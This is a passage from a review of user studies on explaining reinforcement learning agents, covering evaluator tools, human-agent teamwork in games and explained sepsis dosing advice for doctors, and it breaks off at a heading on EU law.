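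| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an object the agent needed | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an object the agent needed | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked access to an object the agent needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

People who saw the pictures were also more satisfied and, unlike those in the StarCraft study, trusted the agent significantly more. But most of them still missed the object the agent didn't need, perhaps because they didn't consider that something irrelevant to the recipe could disrupt the agent. Evaluators need to know about this kind of weakness.

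The result is impressive, but the experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers deliberately trained each agent in an unchanging world and then altered it, so the pictures largely showed the world before the change. Participants could find the cause by spotting the difference. A photograph of the original kitchen might have worked just as well, but no group received one. The researchers also chose which moments to explain, so participants didn't have to ask anything. The method is meant for people who can change the agent's surroundings, but no participant got to do so and see whether the agent then succeeded.

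The idea seems to match what people want. In *Interactive Explanations*, 39% of users, the largest group, found it most useful to learn what would have to change in the environment for the bot to follow their suggestion. Information about the bot's goals, dangers and long-term rewards each got 17%.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents software that can answer "What needed to be different in the past?" by trying out alternatives to the agent's earlier actions. They tested it on an agent that moves bicycles between stations in a simulated bike-sharing system. An answer took 71 seconds on average, which is slow for a conversation. A method that generates counterfactuals, like the altered Ms. Pac-Man images, took less than a millisecond per answer after many hours of training. But 18% of its answers were impossible,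 for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. Gajcin and colleagues haven't yet tested either method's answers with users.

### Questions to a team of agents

Even a simple question such as "When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim?" can be hard to answer when there are several agents. If each robot has its own policy and sees only what is near it, no single policy contains the order of the team's actions. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) reconstruct as much of that order as they can from the robots' records.

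Suppose robot 1 clears an obstacle and then rescues the victim with robot 2, while robot 3 puts out a fire somewhere else. Robot 1 certainly cleared the obstacle before the rescue, because it did both, but the fire may have gone out before or after the rescue. The program draws a diagram with an arrow from the obstacle to the rescue and none between the fire and the rescue. It makes such diagrams for many simulated runs and looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates rescues from everything else. The answer would then be that the obstacle must be cleared and the fire may need to be out.

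The same diagrams can be used to answer "Why don't robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim when only the fire is out?" and "What do the robots do after clearing the obstacle?" The researchers compared this with an older method by Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah, which finds the conditions for a single agent's action. They applied the older method to each robot separately and merged the answers, which did not include the word "may".

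In one study, 21 participants answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations, for all three types of question, and rated these explanations higher on all seven measures. The differences in accuracy were very large, but the test favoured the new method. For example, participants had to select every task that could come next, and only the new explanations listed the uncertain ones. In a separate study with 20 people, Boggess and colleagues compared summaries of the whole team's behaviour. Participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with a summary based on the diagrams and 3.1 with separate flowcharts for each robot.

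Saying that a condition may apply is useful only if the same can't be said of every condition. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the robots worked so independently that the explanation of when they did a task listed 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

### Knowing what to ask

The main objection to all these systems is that people have to know what to ask. Someone who has never thought of lane 2 as a problem won't ask about it, whereas a fixed summary can show a fault that nobody suspected.

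The motorway study offers some evidence for this objection. In a warm-up task, the students had to pick the trigger from a list of four, and all eight who used ASQ-IT found it, most of them quickly. When they had to come up with the possible triggers themselves, only four of the eight succeeded. The two tasks also involved different faults, so the missing list may not be the only reason.

Most of the other studies avoid the problem. Boggess and colleagues wrote the questions for their participants. Madumal and colleagues let people choose only between "why" and "why not" questions and from a short list of actions. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which is about planning software rather than learning agents, compared ready-made questions to a conversation with a language model. It counted only people who had used the explanations at least once, so it can't show how many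 people would never think to ask.

An agent's odd behaviour can give people a reason to ask questions. In *Why?* (2021), all ten participants were most interested in a task where the agent did things they didn't expect, and its answers helped them understand why. But they also wanted guides and tutorials, and a researcher was on hand in case they got stuck. Faults that look like normal behaviour are harder to find this way because nothing prompts a question, as with the Pong agent that watched its opponent but was winning.

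Language models can remove the difficulty of phrasing a question. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses them to interpret questions in everyday language and pass each one to a suitable explanation method. The user still has to specify the alternative action or policy to compare, so the system helps people who know what they want to find out but not how to ask. Amitai and colleagues warn that free text could make ASQ-IT perform worse, because menus limit people to queries the program can handle.

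The researchers suggest starting with a fixed summary and then asking questions about whatever looks strange. Their results fit this idea. Four of the five students who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips included the correct trigger in their first guesses, but most of those four then had no good way to check it. Of the eight students who used ASQ-IT, two included the correct trigger in their first guesses. The numbers are too small to show that the clips led to the better guesses, and the researchers haven't yet tested the two tools together.

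## Deployment: a teammate that shows its decision rules

Unlike an evaluator, who can pause a recording, ask about it and take time over the answer, an end user working alongside a finished agent has to read explanations while both of them keep working. Retzlaff and colleagues therefore want explanations in deployment to be fast, concise and unobtrusive. Two linked studies examined the effect of an agent showing its decision rules to human teammates. In the first, people could respond only by changing how they worked. In the second, they could also rewrite the agent's rules between rounds.

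Both studies took place in video games, which is typical. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) finds that research on robots that learn to share control with a person has led to almost no deployed systems.

### Building a house with a robot in Minecraft

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people build a house with a simulated robot in the video game Minecraft. The house needed 89 parts of eight kinds. The robot could fetch wood and stone, make tools and planks, and leave spare material in a shared chest, but only the person could build. The person and the robot couldn't talk to each other, but the person could always see the robot's view in a corner of the screen.

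The robot used two small decision trees. The first guessed whether the person was building, chopping or crafting. The second used that guess to choose the robot's next job. The researchers compared three displays:

- nothing beyond the robot's view
- a status line that named its current job, such as "Chop Birch Wood"
- the decision tree itself, with the current path highlighted

The first experiment tested situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the program hid the game and displayed questions at three levels.

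| Level | Typical question | Status line compared with nothing | Tree compared with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the robot doing now? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | What does the robot take into account? | Better | Better, and better than the status line |
| Projection | What will the robot do next? | No significant difference | Better |

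So the tree gave people the fullest understanding, at least when they had nothing else to do.

### Faster with a phrase, slower with a tree

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house three times, once with each display. They believed they were working with three different robots, though the policy was always the same. All had at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. The researchers had timed each person building the house alone, and the times fell into two clusters, which they labelled novices (13 people) and experts (17 people).

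Novices finished significantly faster with the status line than with the tree or no explanation. The tree did not help them significantly more than no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing than when it showed only the robot's own choice.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already knew roughly what a helpful robot would do, so the explanation took more of their attention than it was worth. Made-up figures show how this could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a builder checks the display 60 times, and each check takes one second with the status line or three with the tree. Suppose also that either display prevents all duplicated work, such as chopping wood that the robot is already fetching.

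| | Work saved | Net effect of status line | Net effect of tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3 minutes | 2 minutes faster | No change |
| Expert | 30 seconds | 30 seconds slower | 2½ minutes slower |

The experiment didn't measure reading time or awareness during play, so this account remains a hypothesis. The researchers tested awareness separately because interruptions would have disturbed the builders. They also formed the two groups after the fact, and the groups were small.

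Choosing a display based on participants' opinions would have led to the wrong choice. Both novices and experts rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a closer teammate than the robot without explanations, even though the tree made neither group faster.

The result for novices fits the 2024 proposal, which recommends short text for end users and interpretable policies for developers. The experts were also end users, so their result counts against the proposal. Its three roles don't distinguish experienced users from beginners, and here whether an explanation helped depended on the user's experience.

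### What a hand-written policy leaves out

The researchers wrote the trees for the Minecraft robot's policy by hand instead of using reinforcement learning. They adjusted the trees in a pilot study with 30 people until the robot was highly collaborative. They treat the trees as a stand-in for readable policies that a learning method could produce.

Showing a learned agent's tree would probably take up attention too, since reading a tree takes effort wherever it came from. The benefits are less certain. The displayed tree was the robot's actual policy, so it matched the policy exactly, unlike a tree copied from a network. The robot also behaved much as people would expect of a helper, which left less to explain. If a learned agent behaved oddly, even an expert might have a reason to look at the display.

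A less obvious advantage was that the robot finished each job before choosing another, unlike many learned policies, which choose again at every moment. If the status line announced birch wood, the person could count on the robot to finish that job.

In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), participants herding targets in a first-person game did about as well with teammates trained by reinforcement learning as with a rule-based one. This result concerns teamwork in general, not explanations.

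### Letting users edit a learned tree

In the sequel, *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) did train the agent by reinforcement learning. The task was Overcooked, a game where two cooks fetch ingredients, fill pots and deliver soup for a shared score.

They were responding to a fault in existing learned teammates. In one kitchen, the efficient strategy is to pass ingredients across a counter. When a person tried this with a published agent, the agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored 0. When the person adapted to the agent and both cooked separately, the team scored 40. The person could see that the agent wasn't helping but had no way to correct it.

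The new agent's policy was a decision tree that reinforcement learning could train directly, instead of a copy of a network. The difficulty is that learning proceeds by small adjustments, while a yes-or-no question either flips or doesn't. The method starts from soft questions:

share sent down one branch = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of facts about the kitchen, w their weights, b a threshold and α the sharpness of the split. The program then reduces each question to a yes-or-no test of a single fact, but still uses the smooth formula to calculate how to adjust the test. The tree's leaves hold probabilities for whole actions, such as "get an onion".

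Small trees train badly, so the researchers started with 256 leaves and then pruned the branches that no situation could reach. For example, if a tree has already checked whether a pot is full, one branch of a repeated check further down can never be reached. Pruning left the policy's behaviour unchanged and reduced the trees to two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other.

Fifty people, ten per condition, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In the first, a barrier forced the cooks to pass items to each other. The second was larger and let them work separately, but they earned more per dish by combining ingredients.

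| Teammate | Between rounds | Significant improvement over four rounds in the larger kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | The user read the tree and changed it | Yes |
| Self-adjusting tree | The agent retrained for five minutes, partly on the user's play, and the user read the result | Yes |
| Visible tree | The user read the unchanged tree | No |
| Hidden tree | The user took a break | No |
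| Neural network | The user took a break | No |

Participants who could edit the tree were able to add questions up to a depth of four, swap actions and change probabilities, with no time limit. In the larger kitchen, they scored significantly higher in the final round than participants who could only read the tree. Reading the tree brought no measurable benefit over not seeing it. This isn't surprising, since the tree had only two or three leaves and a few minutes of play would reveal most of what it contained.

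In the kitchen with the barrier, the neural network beat all four kinds of tree when the researchers compared each person's best round, although several people who edited their tree surpassed the network's best score in the last two rounds. In the larger kitchen, the network beat every tree except the editable one, and those two didn't differ significantly. People rated the editable tree and the network about equally as teammates.

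The network had started with a large advantage, as the scores with simulated partners show:

| Policy | Kitchen with barrier | Larger kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tree | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network | 403 | 295 |
| Hand-written, each cook working alone | – | 306 |
| Hand-written, cooks sharing ingredients | – | 408 |

The study therefore compares a weak agent that people can read and improve with a strong one that they can't. It doesn't show how much readability helps or hurts when agents are equally strong. For a user who cares only about getting soup, the network was the safer choice. But in the larger kitchen, no human team came close to the hand-written strategy's 408 points, so people didn't work well with the network's unreadable policy either.

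Editing also moves part of development into deployment. An end user, as Retzlaff and colleagues define the role, can't judge whether a policy is correct, but the people editing the policy had to. In the larger kitchen, people who knew decision trees improved more. The editing interface scored 58 out of 100 for usability on average, with some ratings above 75 and others below 35. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes that users discuss a finished round with a language model, which would then change the readable policy for them. This might help people who can describe a fault but can't edit a tree, though the paper leaves the idea to future work.

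### Studying the agent before working with it

In Overcooked, people read the tree between rounds, so they didn't have to read while cooking. LangXRL also separates studying from playing. Wu, Yan and colleagues built LangXRL after interviewing ten practitioners, and tested it with seven developers and seven end users (*Decisions that Explain Themselves*, 2022).

The system finds what influenced a decision by hiding whole objects, much as a saliency map hides small patches. It then links these influences across time and fills in a sentence such as "I observed a pedestrian moving rightward, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian." Users can also edit what the agent observed and see whether its action changes.

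The comparison system also produced sentences, but it had learned them from reasons people wrote down. One practitioner had complained that a system of this kind gave anticipation of the next traffic light as the reason a car sped up, when the reason was probably that the road went downhill.

Developers looked for ten decisions per task that the researchers had replaced. In the driving task, they found 87.1% with LangXRL and 66.2% with the other system. All participants then took over one car in a simulated town, or one unit in a StarCraft II battle, while reinforcement learning agents controlled the others.

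| | LangXRL | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| Drives that reached the destination without a collision | 90.3% | 68.4% |
| StarCraft II battles won | 65.2% | 51.5% |

These differences are large, but the figures need some caution. The paper's summary gives improvements of 25.1% and 16.9%, which match neither the percentage-point differences nor the relative gains. Fourteen people playing ten episodes each also can't produce a rate of 90.3%. Everyone used both systems, and Wu and colleagues don't give the order, so practice may have contributed to the differences. No one played without explanations, so part of the gap could come from misleading sentences in the comparison system.

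LangXRL served both developers and end users, which is evidence against strictly dividing techniques by role. However, its end users had time to study the explanations, as developers do. Participants found these explanations slightly harder to understand than the plain sentences (median ratings of 4.5 and 5 out of 7), and the difference would matter more during a drive.

Preparation can also have drawbacks. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people flew search missions with a rule-based AI aircraft. Some first read a six-page description of it, some flew a practice round with it, and a control group did neither. Those who read the description adopted good strategies fastest, such as sending the sturdier AI aircraft towards enemy weapons, but they became more cautious, which kept them from high scores. People who practised took more risks and experimented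 more, but understood the aircraft's workings less well. Most participants found the exact formulas for its priorities too complex to use during play. The researchers recommend combining reading with practice.

### Explanations on demand

If reading explanations takes attention, one remedy is to let people decide when to read them. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested this in a game where a person walks to one of four workstations and an agent must guess which one and bring the right tool. Whenever the person moves away from a station, the agent multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales the rest. With two equally likely stations left, one step away from the first raises the other's probability to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.025), or about 95.2%. This is just over the agent's 95% threshold, so the agent sets off.

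Of the 279 people in the analysis, some always saw which stations the agent still considered possible, some could press a button to see them, and the rest never saw them. The three groups needed about the same number of steps and amount of time. The displays did not add to people's workload, and people who used the button more often did no better.

This doesn't show that the remedy fails, because the permanent display did no harm that a button could have prevented. The score counted steps instead of seconds, so players could look for as long as they liked without affecting their score. A fair test would need a task like the Minecraft build, where the permanent display slowed experts down.

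*What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, 2025) found that passengers understood a self-driving car's decisions better when they received text answers to their questions than when they only watched the car. A passenger has more attention to spare than someone building under time pressure, so text answers may suit vehicles better than teamwork.

People don't always want to ask, either. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built a coloured tower from memory while a robot brought blocks and pointed out errors, either on request or unprompted. The robot's help made the task take longer, but 67% of participants preferred unprompted help. The study tested assistance rather than explanation, but it suggests that even people who would welcome the information might not press a help button to get it.

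### Announcing the next move

An agent can also tell people only what it is about to do. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tried this in Overcooked with a learned policy. One part of the agent picks a subtask, such as placing an onion in a pot, and another carries it out. Naming the subtask is a faithful explanation because choosing it is a real step in the agent's decision.

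In a pilot, eight students couldn't keep up with a constant stream of announcements. The final system made an announcement only when the person was in the way, a crucial step was due, the agent had walked a certain distance or its subtask had changed, and then waited at least six seconds before making another.

Thirty-eight people, mostly keen gamers, played four games of 80 seconds.

| | No messages | Text | Speech |
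|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The differences in score and improvement weren't significant. Fernandes and Sardinha see a hint that messages help people adapt faster, but the group with messages may have started lower and had more room to improve. If scores rose in a straight line, the averages imply that people with messages went from about 100 to 128 points, and people without them from about 118 to 132.

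Speech significantly weakened people's bond with the agent, probably because the policy chose its subtask again at every time step, ten times a second, and often dropped the one the agent had just announced. One participant noticed that the agent announced one thing "and then did B or C". Each message was true when the agent produced it, but people took it as a promise about what the agent would do next. Text did less damage, perhaps because several people overlooked it. The quality of the computer voice may also have contributed.

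The hand-written Minecraft robot avoided this problem. A teammate needs an explanation to be faithful to the agent's current decision, but also needs that decision to last long enough to plan around. The researchers propose agents that commit to a subtask for longer and consider the person's goals.

Physical robots have had more success with simple signals. In *Visual Proactivity* (2026), handovers were more efficient and predictable when the robot showed its intentions visually. *Help or Hindrance* (2025) tested a robot in teams working under time pressure, and workload fell when it used speech to help people find objects and lights to remind them of tasks. A light can signal that a task is due but can't tell people where an object is, as speech can. Speech takes time, though, and *Timing the Message* (2025) points out that a more informative message takes longer to deliver and may arrive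 too late to act on.

Studies of automated vehicles also support limiting what the system explains. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, showing the car's own planned path raised trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users raised cognitive load. Additional explanations on a phone brought no benefit.

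### Warning that the agent is unsure

An agent could warn the person only when it isn't confident, so that the person has to pay attention only when the agent might need help. The vehicle paper describes two earlier tests of this kind of warning with opposite effects on trust. In one, a simple, human-like symbol for uncertainty increased both trust and awareness of the situation. In the other, abstract bars made drivers trust the automation less but take over sooner.

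The second result may be the better one. If the car really was unreliable at that moment, lower trust and an earlier takeover were appropriate. A warning should bring trust into line with the agent's ability, which sometimes means reducing it. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system by Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada that monitors how much people rely on it and alerts them when they seem to trust it too much or too little, so it doesn't interrupt people whose trust is already about right.

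A warning is more useful if it also shows what kind of help the agent needs. A common design hands control of a robot arm to the operator whenever the arm's possible next actions vary too much. The system in *REALM* (2025) instead uses lights on the arm to show the kind of help needed, so the operator doesn't have to work out the problem before responding.

All these warnings depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, so they fail when it is confidently wrong. The Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle would probably have given no warning until the opponent disappeared. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) instead prepares the operator with a summary of a driving agent's policy, chosen to help them decide when to take over. Its first user results are promising, but participants' expectations of how the agent would drive varied considerably.

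## Deployment: doctors who receive dosing advice

A doctor who follows bad dosing advice can harm a patient and is accountable for it. The 2024 proposal expects only end users in deployment, but doctors are domain experts. They can't retrain the agent, but they can accept, change or reject each recommendation. Explanations go only from the agent to the doctor. In the main studies, doctors prescribed for written cases or a mannequin, so no patient's treatment depended on the result.

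### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors try to keep blood pressure up with intravenous fluids and, if those aren't enough, with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients who need vasopressors die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), and doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

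Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, had an agent learn this balance from hospital records. They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston and defined the problem as follows:

- The state is the patient's condition over four hours. A program sorts 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory values, into one of 750 groups of similar cases.
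- The action is one of 25 treatments, which combine five dose levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.
- The reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with nothing in between.

The agent learned from a fixed set of records without treating anyone, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. The program counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment, left out rare combinations, and calculated which treatment had the highest expected return in each state.

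The researchers then applied the policy to 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. On average, the policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones died least often.

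If we ignore the slight discount on later rewards, those two values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. That would be an extraordinary improvement, especially as Komorowski and colleagues note that new treatments had failed to reduce sepsis deaths for more than a decade.

### Why old records can't settle the question

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined nearly the same setup, and three of the AI Clinician's developers were among them. The difficulty is that the records show what happened under the doctors' decisions, not under the agent's. The usual remedy gives each patient a weight:

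weight = product over all steps of (probability that the agent would give the treatment / probability that doctors would give it)

If doctors choose the agent's preferred treatment half the time, each step where the doctor and the agent agree doubles the patient's weight, and a single disagreement reduces it to 0. After 13 steps, the average stay in this data, only one patient in 2¹³ = 8,192 would still have a nonzero weight.

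The real figures were almost as bad. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the agent's preferred treatment throughout, and their stays averaged just 3.7 steps. Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of 0 by assuming the agent would depart from its recommendation 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but those whose doctors chose differently still count for very little.

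The patients who remain can also be unusual. With one version of the method, the best policy appeared to be never giving either treatment, because the only usable records came from patients who hadn't needed either.

Gottesman and colleagues also undermine the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations. They drew the same graph for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and both looked about as good as the recommended doses. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. Most dose levels are tiny compared with the largest, so nearly any policy will seem to agree with the doctors of patients who were less ill.

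Researchers were still finding such problems in 2026. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) examines a sepsis benchmark that has to assume what happens when a policy picks a treatment the records don't cover. Under one assumption, a random policy scores about the same as doctors (0.780 versus 0.782), but under another, which ends the episode, it scores far lower (0.008 versus 0.416). *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports that a standard evaluation on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients estimated a small but statistically significant benefit from a learned policy. As the title indicates, such a benefit can come from differences between patients rather than better treatment. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that cutting records into fixed time steps, as the AI Clinician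 does, can produce policies that handle irregularly timed decisions badly, and that the usual checks on past data don't reveal this.

### Does an explanation change the prescription?

A doctor who receives a recommendation from such a system therefore can't rely on its record alone. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested whether an explanation affects what doctors do with the advice. The team included the AI Clinician's lead developer. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both drugs for patients described on a computer screen. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each:

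- patient data only
- the data and a chart of doses that other doctors had given to patients in the same state
- the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data, the recommended doses and an explanation

The researchers measured how far the average prescription for a patient moved, in either direction, from what doctors prescribed with the data alone.

| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
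|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

So the recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation had no further effect. The explanation didn't noticeably slow the doctors either, unlike the decision tree that distracted experienced Minecraft players. A larger change in prescriptions wouldn't necessarily have been better, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. The researchers chose sepsis partly for that reason, since most earlier medical studies had used diagnoses with a known answer.

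The explanation was also poorly suited to this purpose. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average of their group. From that list, a doctor can see why the program put the patient in that group, but not why patients in that group should get that dose. Several doctors commented that the measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible as reasons. The result is therefore good evidence against this kind of explanation but weak evidence against explanations in general.

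Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings didn't correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Asking people about an explanation revealed little about its effect here, as it had with the Ms. Pac-Man players who felt sure of wrong answers. The doctors rated evidence from randomised trials as more important than evidence from past records (3.33 against 3.01).

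### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The main safety argument for explanations is that they help people notice bad advice. The same group tested whether they do in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses where 19 of them looked, because the eye-tracking glasses didn't work reliably for the rest.

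Each doctor saw six patients. The doctor examined each patient and prescribed, then saw a recommendation with four explanations and prescribed again. The doctor also had to say whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. The researchers wrote all the advice themselves and made it unsafe for two of the six patients by recommending extreme overdoses or underdoses.

The explanations were of types that reinforcement learning systems can produce: a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three past cases that most influenced the agent's learning.

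Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In the paper's summary, the first figure is 92% because it also includes doctors who asked a senior colleague for help. Doctors did not stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, though they asked for help in roughly half of those cases. Less extreme errors would probably be harder to catch. When the nurse argued for following unsafe advice, two junior doctors gave in.

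Rejecting advice didn't make doctors immune to it. Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each doctor moved towards the recommendation:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

Suppose a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10, sees an unsafe recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18. The doctor has moved 0.08 of the 0.40 gap towards the recommendation, so the influence is 0.08/0.40 = 0.2. The doctor may well have rejected the 0.50 dose, but still nearly doubled the planned one. In the experiment, influence didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

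The eye-tracking data suggest that doctors didn't use the explanations to detect the danger. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. They didn't look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin, as they might have if they were trying to work out what was wrong. They probably recognised an extreme dose from experience.

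This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Fixations on each explanation rose from 75 to 94, but the researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to tell whether this was chance. They also showed the same explanations with safe and unsafe advice, so doctors could at most have noticed that an explanation didn't fit the dose. The experiment therefore couldn't show how well a faithful explanation of a bad decision would help doctors recognize that the decision was bad.

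Explanations can even make over-reliance worse. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which people without medical training followed advice more when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor. The participants seem to have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations didn't stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations for antidepressants.

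### Different explanations or better evidence

These results may mean that doctors got the wrong explanations. A list of measurements doesn't help someone decide whether a dose is right for a particular patient. It might help more to know how similar patients fared, how uncertain the estimate is, or how many patients in the records received that treatment at all. That number would be especially relevant to a learned policy, because a warning that the records contain almost no comparable cases would reveal recommendations with little evidence behind them. Gottesman and colleagues found, for example, that their agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because hardly any such patients had gone untreated and the known treatments had poor outcomes.

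In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians worked through real cases with explained sepsis recommendations. According to HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs*, they responded in four ways, by ignoring the advice, relying on it, considering it or negotiating with it. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) examined which information helps clinicians reconsider. Seeing what other doctors had done led many to question their first choice, and seeing differences in risk between treatments helped them weigh the options. But the paper presents these as promising ideas to test quantitatively, and clinicians disliked interventions in decisions they considered routine.

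Past cases don't always help either. In the simulated ward, doctors rated the three influential training cases 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. But these were the cases that had most affected the agent's learning, not necessarily those of the patients most similar to the current one.

The largest recent experiment complicates the argument for giving doctors more information. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical-care physicians on difficult written cases. Their system finds the 100 most similar past cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them, without using reinforcement learning. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one form of advice and withheld it for one case. Five experts had rated every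 possible treatment beforehand.

| Advice | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The researchers expected less prescriptive advice to make physicians think for themselves, but a single recommendation did significantly better than advice on which options to avoid. No form of advice did significantly better than none. Physicians often improved a poor recommendation by choosing a similar treatment, for example by accepting the fluid dose but changing the vasopressors. Several said the advice made them think harder about the patient. When given several options, some were confused, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".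 The experiment varied the form of the advice rather than the reasons for it, so it doesn't rule out that better explanations would help, though it suggests they should be short.

The other reading is that no explanation can replace validation. An entirely faithful explanation of the agent's calculation can still justify a harmful dose if the calculation relies on misleading records. Doctors can't reliably catch this by judging whether the reasons sound plausible, because the system is partly meant to find treatments they wouldn't have chosen, and the reasons for those are likely to seem strange. Rejecting all the strange advice would keep the system from improving on current practice, but doctors need some basis other than plausibility for trusting the advice they accept.

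Trials could provide that ground. Festor and colleagues mention a kidney injury alert system that performed well on past data but made outcomes worse in real use. *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a 2026 clinical review, holds that decision support can't replace causal evidence and needs prospective validation before it guides treatment. Such validation is rare, according to *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025), a protocol for testing an AI system that supports the care of ventilated patients. Sivaraman and colleagues give a reason to include doctors in these trials. On past data, their system looked better overall than the doctors who had treated the patients, but its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. Physicians who saw its advice made much better decisions than the advice alone would have produced.

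For the AI Clinician, the second reading is more convincing. The system's main weakness is that nobody can tell from old records whether its doses save lives, and a better display wouldn't change that. But a trial shows only how well advice works on average, and a doctor still has to recognise the patient for whom it is wrong. Explanations might help with that if doctors can check them. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports such a benefit for chest X-rays, where a doctor can look at the part of the image the explanation refers to. Doctors can't immediately check a sepsis dose in this way, so information about uncertainty and missing data seems the most promising thing to test next.

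### What EU law requires

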